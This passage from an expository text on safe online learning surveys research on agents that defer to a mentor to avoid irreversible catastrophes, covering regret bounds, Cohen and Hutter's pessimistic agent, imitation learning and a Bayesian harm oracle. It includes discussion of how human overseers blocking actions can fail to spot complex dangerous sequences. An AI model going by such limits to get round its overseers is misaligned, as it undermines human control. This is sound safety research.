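In all three rows p_k tends to zero, but in the first the robot is certain to fail eventually. Since 1 − p is at most e^(−p), the chance of surviving K episodes is at most exp(−(p_1 + … + p_K)), which tends to zero as K grows if the sum of all the p_k is infinite. If that sum is finite and no single p_k equals 1, the chance of surviving forever is positive. The Borel–Cantelli lemma uses the same condition. A total that grows like √K is good when mistakes are recoverable, but it makes eventual failure certain when they are not. If p_1 + … + p_K = √K, the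 chance of surviving 100 episodes is at most e^(−10), or about 0.00005.

A whole-run bound implies more when the first violation ends the run. A fixed δ did not make p_k tend to zero in the earlier setting, but it does here because each run can contain at most one violation. If the robot survives forever with probability at least 0.99, the product of the terms 1 − p_k is positive, so the p_k have a finite sum and tend to zero.

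### Asking a mentor

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) define the learner's objective as the product of its payoffs over T rounds, where an action's payoff is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. In each round, the learner sees an input and either picks an action itself or asks a mentor and takes the action the mentor would take. The learner never sees the payoffs, because in practice we observe whether a catastrophe happened, but not how likely it was. Regret is the mentor's chance of surviving all T rounds minus the learner's.

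A learner that asks the supervisor in every round has no regret, so the goal is for both the expected regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks to tend to zero as the number of rounds T grows. The regret requirement concerns the total chance of catastrophe over the run, not the average per round.

To ask less often, the learner has to apply the mentor's answers to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that using the mentor's answer for input x′ on a different input x lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

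Suppose the robot chooses each day between a riverside path and a road, and the input is the river level, from 0 to 1. The mentor takes the path when the level is below 0.6 and the road when it is above. With L = 1, the path at a level of 0.61 can be at most about 0.01 riskier than the road, because the mentor still takes the path just below 0.6. The assumption requires the two routes to be almost equally safe where the mentor switches. It holds if the mentor leaves the path well before the water reaches it, but fails if the path floods suddenly at 0.6.

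### Mentors who are too hard to predict

Plaut and colleagues prove that local generalization is not enough by itself. If the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the worst-case regret tends to 1, which means that the learner almost certainly does not survive, even though the mentor is certain to.

The proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and knowing which one doesn't help identify the safe action in any other section. The wrong action carries no risk at the edges of a section and the highest risk L allows in the middle.

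With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and L = 1, a learner that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections without one. It has to guess in those sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of them. That makes about 450,000 wrong actions with an average risk of 1/40,000 each. These risks add up to 11.25, so the learner survives with probability about one in 77,000. The number of sections has to lie between the number of questions and the number of rounds. With fewer sections the learner could ask about all of them, and with many more each mistake would add too little risk.

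### Mentors whose policy is learnable

The mentor in this proof can switch between actions in any pattern. The positive result excludes such mentors by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a policy matching every possible combination of answers. It is 1 for mentors who switch from path to road at some unknown river level. The inputs must also be spread out enough that no range of river levels comes up more often than a fixed multiple of its frequency under a uniform distribution. If an adversary can choose the inputs freely, the class must have finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition.

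The algorithm combines two rules:

1. It keeps a weight for each candidate policy and follows a policy drawn according to these weights. In randomly chosen rounds it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answer.
2. Before acting, it looks for an earlier input that is close to the present one and for which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. If there is none, it asks.

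The first rule limits the number of mistakes, and the second limits the loss from each. With one-dimensional inputs and a million rounds, the algorithm asks at random in 10% of rounds and counts inputs as close if they differ by at most 0.0001. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it makes about 100 mistakes that each lose at most 0.0001, so the bound on its regret is about 0.01. Including the logarithms multiplies this bound by about 127, which raises it above 1. After a billion rounds, the bound with logarithms is about 0.29.

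For inputs with n dimensions, regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). With ten dimensions and a million rounds, these rates give a regret of 0.52 and 720,000 questions, before including constants and logarithmic factors.

As with the earlier guarantees for runs of known length, the total risk shrinks only as the planned length T grows, because risk already taken remains. If the learner starts with a run of a million rounds and doubles the length at each restart, the leading terms for one-dimensional inputs are 0.01, 0.0079, 0.0063, …, which sum to about 0.05. The logarithms increase this total, but it stays finite.

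### Mistakes that change what comes next

In this model the learner only has to survive. A robot also has to earn reward, and its actions determine which states it reaches. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to Markov decision processes in which some states are impossible to leave and nobody resets the learner.

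Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. This is a permanent version of the earlier choice between two unknown driving modes. Some earlier work compares the learner with a good policy on the states the learner actually reaches. By that measure, a learner in Hell performs optimally, since all actions there are equally bad. Plaut and colleagues instead compare separate runs by the mentor and the learner from the same starting state, which counts all the reward that a learner in Hell misses.

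Their proof reuses the survival result. The learner never sees payoffs, so its behaviour cannot depend on the payoffs chosen in the proof. The same regret bound therefore applies when payoffs are defined from the probability of moving into any given set of states. Because this holds for every set at once, the learner's states must be distributed almost like the mentor's. Lost reward over T steps is then at most T + 1 times the regret in the survival problem.

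Over T steps in n dimensions, lost reward and the number of questions are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For a million steps, this expression is about 32,000 with one dimension and 534,000 with ten, out of a maximum of a million. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues describe the bounds as "only barely sublinear" when n is large and the algorithm as not ready for practical use. They suggest that data collected before learning starts could help considerably, because the learner would not need to ask questions across the whole space.

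### Acting on the worst plausible world

Local generalization requires a measure of distance between situations. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, do without one. Their agent starts with a list of possible world models, which may be infinitely long, and a prior weight for each. The models may depend on the entire history, so the agent never has to see the same state twice. At each step it does the following:

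1. It updates the weights of the world models, and of a second list of models of the mentor, by Bayes' rule.
2. It collects the most probable world models until they cover more than a share β of the total weight.
3. It computes each policy's expected discounted reward in the worst of these models, and selects the policy for which this pessimistic value is highest.
4. It draws one world model and one mentor model at random according to their weights. If the mentor would earn more in that world than the pessimistic value, by more than a random positive amount, the agent lets the mentor act. It also does so if the pessimistic value is zero.

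Suppose a model with weight 0.90 predicts a reward of 0.9 for taking a steep ramp. Another, with weight 0.08, predicts that the ramp will destroy the robot and end all reward. Both predict 0.5 for the flat road. With β = 0.85, the robot considers only the first model and prefers the ramp. With β = 0.95, it considers both and prefers the road.

Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem covers any event E that has never happened before and that a program can detect within given limits on time and memory. If β is close enough to 1, then with probability as close to 1 as desired, the agent is never the first to cause E. Either the mentor causes it first, or E never happens. The designer does not have to describe or anticipate E.

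The proof compares the true world, μ, with a model μ_E that behaves identically until E happens and gives zero reward ever after. Nobody has to write μ_E down. Until E happens, the data fit both models equally well, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed. Unlucky data can lower the true model's weight, but the probability that it ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. If β is high enough, μ_E therefore probably stays among the models the agent considers. While it does, any policy that would cause E has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers to the mentor.

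The probability that this fails at any time is at most

(1 − β) / w(μ_E),

where w(μ_E) is the prior weight of the copy. If that weight is one in a million, a 1% failure probability requires 1 − β = 10⁻⁸. If the weight halves with each bit of program length and the copy takes 100 bits to write, it requires about 8 × 10⁻³³. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, so that the true model starts with a larger weight.

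The bound covers the agent's whole lifetime. For a catastrophe that the mentor never causes, it is a lower bound on the survival product, so the sum of the p_k must be finite.

The guarantee for E ends once E has happened. If the mentor damages a parked car, "damages a parked car" is no longer unprecedented, although "damages an ambulance" may still be. The agent also avoids new events that are harmless or beneficial, for the same reason it avoids harmful ones.

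### Keeping up with the mentor

Such caution could leave the agent doing very little, but Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability one, the value of its policy eventually at least matches the mentor's and the probability of deferring tends to zero. Over time, all the models in the leading set come to predict correctly the results of the agent's own behaviour. If a plausible model of the mentor, combined with a plausible model of the world, still predicted a higher value, the agent would keep deferring and would learn what the mentor's policy really earns. The planner can choose that policy too, so its pessimistic value cannot stay below the mentor's.

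This result gives no convergence rate, and it compares the agent's and mentor's policies from the agent's current situation. An agent in a trap would count as matching a mentor in the same trap, so any guarantee that the agent avoids traps must come from the safety theorem.

The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin at every step, and heads earns 1 while tails earns 0.5. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, so an observer who tests the coin is certain to become 99% sure that it is biased. This would be unlikely if the mentor always acted. But by the safety theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably does not make the choice that brings the observer to 99%. The mentor must therefore usually make it, after the agent's choices have brought the observer close to that threshold. This means that a mentor who is safe when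 acting alone may not be safe when taking over from someone else.

### Why the agent cannot be built as defined

With an infinite list of models, Bayes' rule requires an infinite sum. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates the agent, but it examines every possible future up to the planning horizon. With two actions, two observations and two rewards, each step has eight possible combinations. For a discount factor of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps, so the algorithm would have to examine about 10⁴¹⁴ futures for each decision.

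A simpler successor, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), has the same problem. It replaces the worst-case search with a prior that allows for rewards as low as −L, although real rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, the agent could lose far more than it could gain by trying something new. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, and at random times to learn. The number of steps on which the agent does clearly worse than its best mentor grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3).

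The random handovers become rare slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99, after a million steps, a handover starts with probability 1% per step and lasts about 230 steps, so a mentor is still in control about 70% of the time. After a billion steps, a mentor is in control about 26% of the time.

To prevent the agent from being the first to cause an event, L must be at least 2^(K+C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that detects the event and C is an unknown constant. Even if C were zero, an event with a 30-bit description, which is shorter than four characters of text, would need an L of about a billion. With that L and a prior weight of 0.01 on the true world, the upper bound on the expected number of steps handed over for safety is about 460 billion.

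Imitation is easier to compute. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) studies a learner that only copies a demonstrator. The learner takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator assigns to that action, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. If one model gives driving slow and driving fast a probability of 0.5 each and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the learner drives slow with probability 0.2, drives fast with 0.5 and asks with 0.3. This bounds the learner's probability of causing an event that would be unlikely under the demonstrator, without requiring resets.

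In their toy example, a travel agent recommends restaurants to clients who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. Over 20 runs, the learner asked for help an average of about 487 times in roughly 12,300 recommendations, and no client left. However, a faithful imitator does not outperform its demonstrator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes a compromise in which a learner maximises reward while staying close to such an imitator. This learner may need human oversight indefinitely.

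### Assumptions about the mentor

All these guarantees are relative to the mentor. If the mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster per round, the chance of surviving a million rounds is 37%, and a learner with no regret does no better. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for it. The coin example shows that the mentor's safety record should also include situations that the learner created. Ebtekar and Cohen list this among the open problems of their approach.

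The mentor also has to answer before the learner acts. A surgeon supervising a surgical robot may manage this if the robot can pause. The race car in the previous section made 60 decisions per second, and no driver can respond that fast. A large fleet also needs many mentors. If 1,000 robots ask on 10% of their trips and each answer takes as long as a trip, they keep 100 mentors fully occupied. The proofs let the share of questions fall over time, but most questions come early, when a new fleet starts work.

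In some schemes, a human watches the learner and blocks catastrophic actions. Cohen and Hutter object that a person may fail to recognise a disastrous sequence of actions, even one so complex that they would never carry it out themselves. In Cohen and Hutter's design, as in those of Plaut and of Ebtekar and their colleagues, the learner decides when to ask for help, and the mentor only has to know one safe action rather than recognise dangerous ones.

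This leaves the learner to notice when a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues assume that it can measure distances between states perfectly, and compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which does not exist. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, the learner must measure a large distance between the two images.

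A computed warning could do part of the mentor's job. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) gives an upper bound on the true probability that an action causes harm. To compute it, each theory's current weight is multiplied by the probability of harm that theory predicts, and the largest product is divided by δ times the prior weight of the true theory. The bound holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05 and a prior weight of 0.01, the divisor is 0.0005. If actions are allowed only when the bound is below 1%, a theory that predicts certain harm blocks the action until the theory's weight falls below five in a million. Unlike the pessimistic agent, this method needs an explicit definition of harm.

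### Can a learner do without help?

The usual reply to these objections is that the agent needs some outside help. In the Heaven or Hell problem, no agent can work out which untried action is safe, however intelligent it is. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a more general result about agents whose performance tends to the best possible in every computable environment. Such an agent can never stop exploring, because something it has not tried recently might be better. Unless the agent can get near-maximal reward forever, every event with probability one either happens or becomes permanently impossible for the agent to cause. The agent is therefore either destroyed or becomes unable to cause its own destruction, which Cohen, Catt and Hutter regard as incapacity.

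An agent can avoid this result by pursuing a weaker goal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor and only has to match the mentor's performance.

The help does not have to come from a person during training. In *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), Liaw and Plaut note that a mentor may be too expensive for every deployed system, or may arrive too late. Their learner can abstain in any round for a reward of zero. Abstaining plays the role of the known safe policy in earlier sections. Otherwise, the learner commits to an existing policy that works well on familiar inputs but may do unlimited damage on unfamiliar ones. The reward for committing can change only at a limited rate as inputs become less familiar.

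A learner that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough that their average distance from the familiar ones is infinite. Standard algorithms that begin by trying every action once always commit in the first round. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm commits only when the input is within a trusted region and the data collected so far do not show that committing is harmful. For inputs drawn independently from any fixed distribution, its regret grows more slowly than T, although the bound worsens exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

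The algorithm needs some inputs close enough to familiar ones to learn from. Suppose that in a run of T rounds every input lies at distance T from the familiar ones, and that committing earns either 1 or 1 − LT. A learner that commits even once may lose about LT, while one that always abstains may miss a total reward of T. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret in this case.
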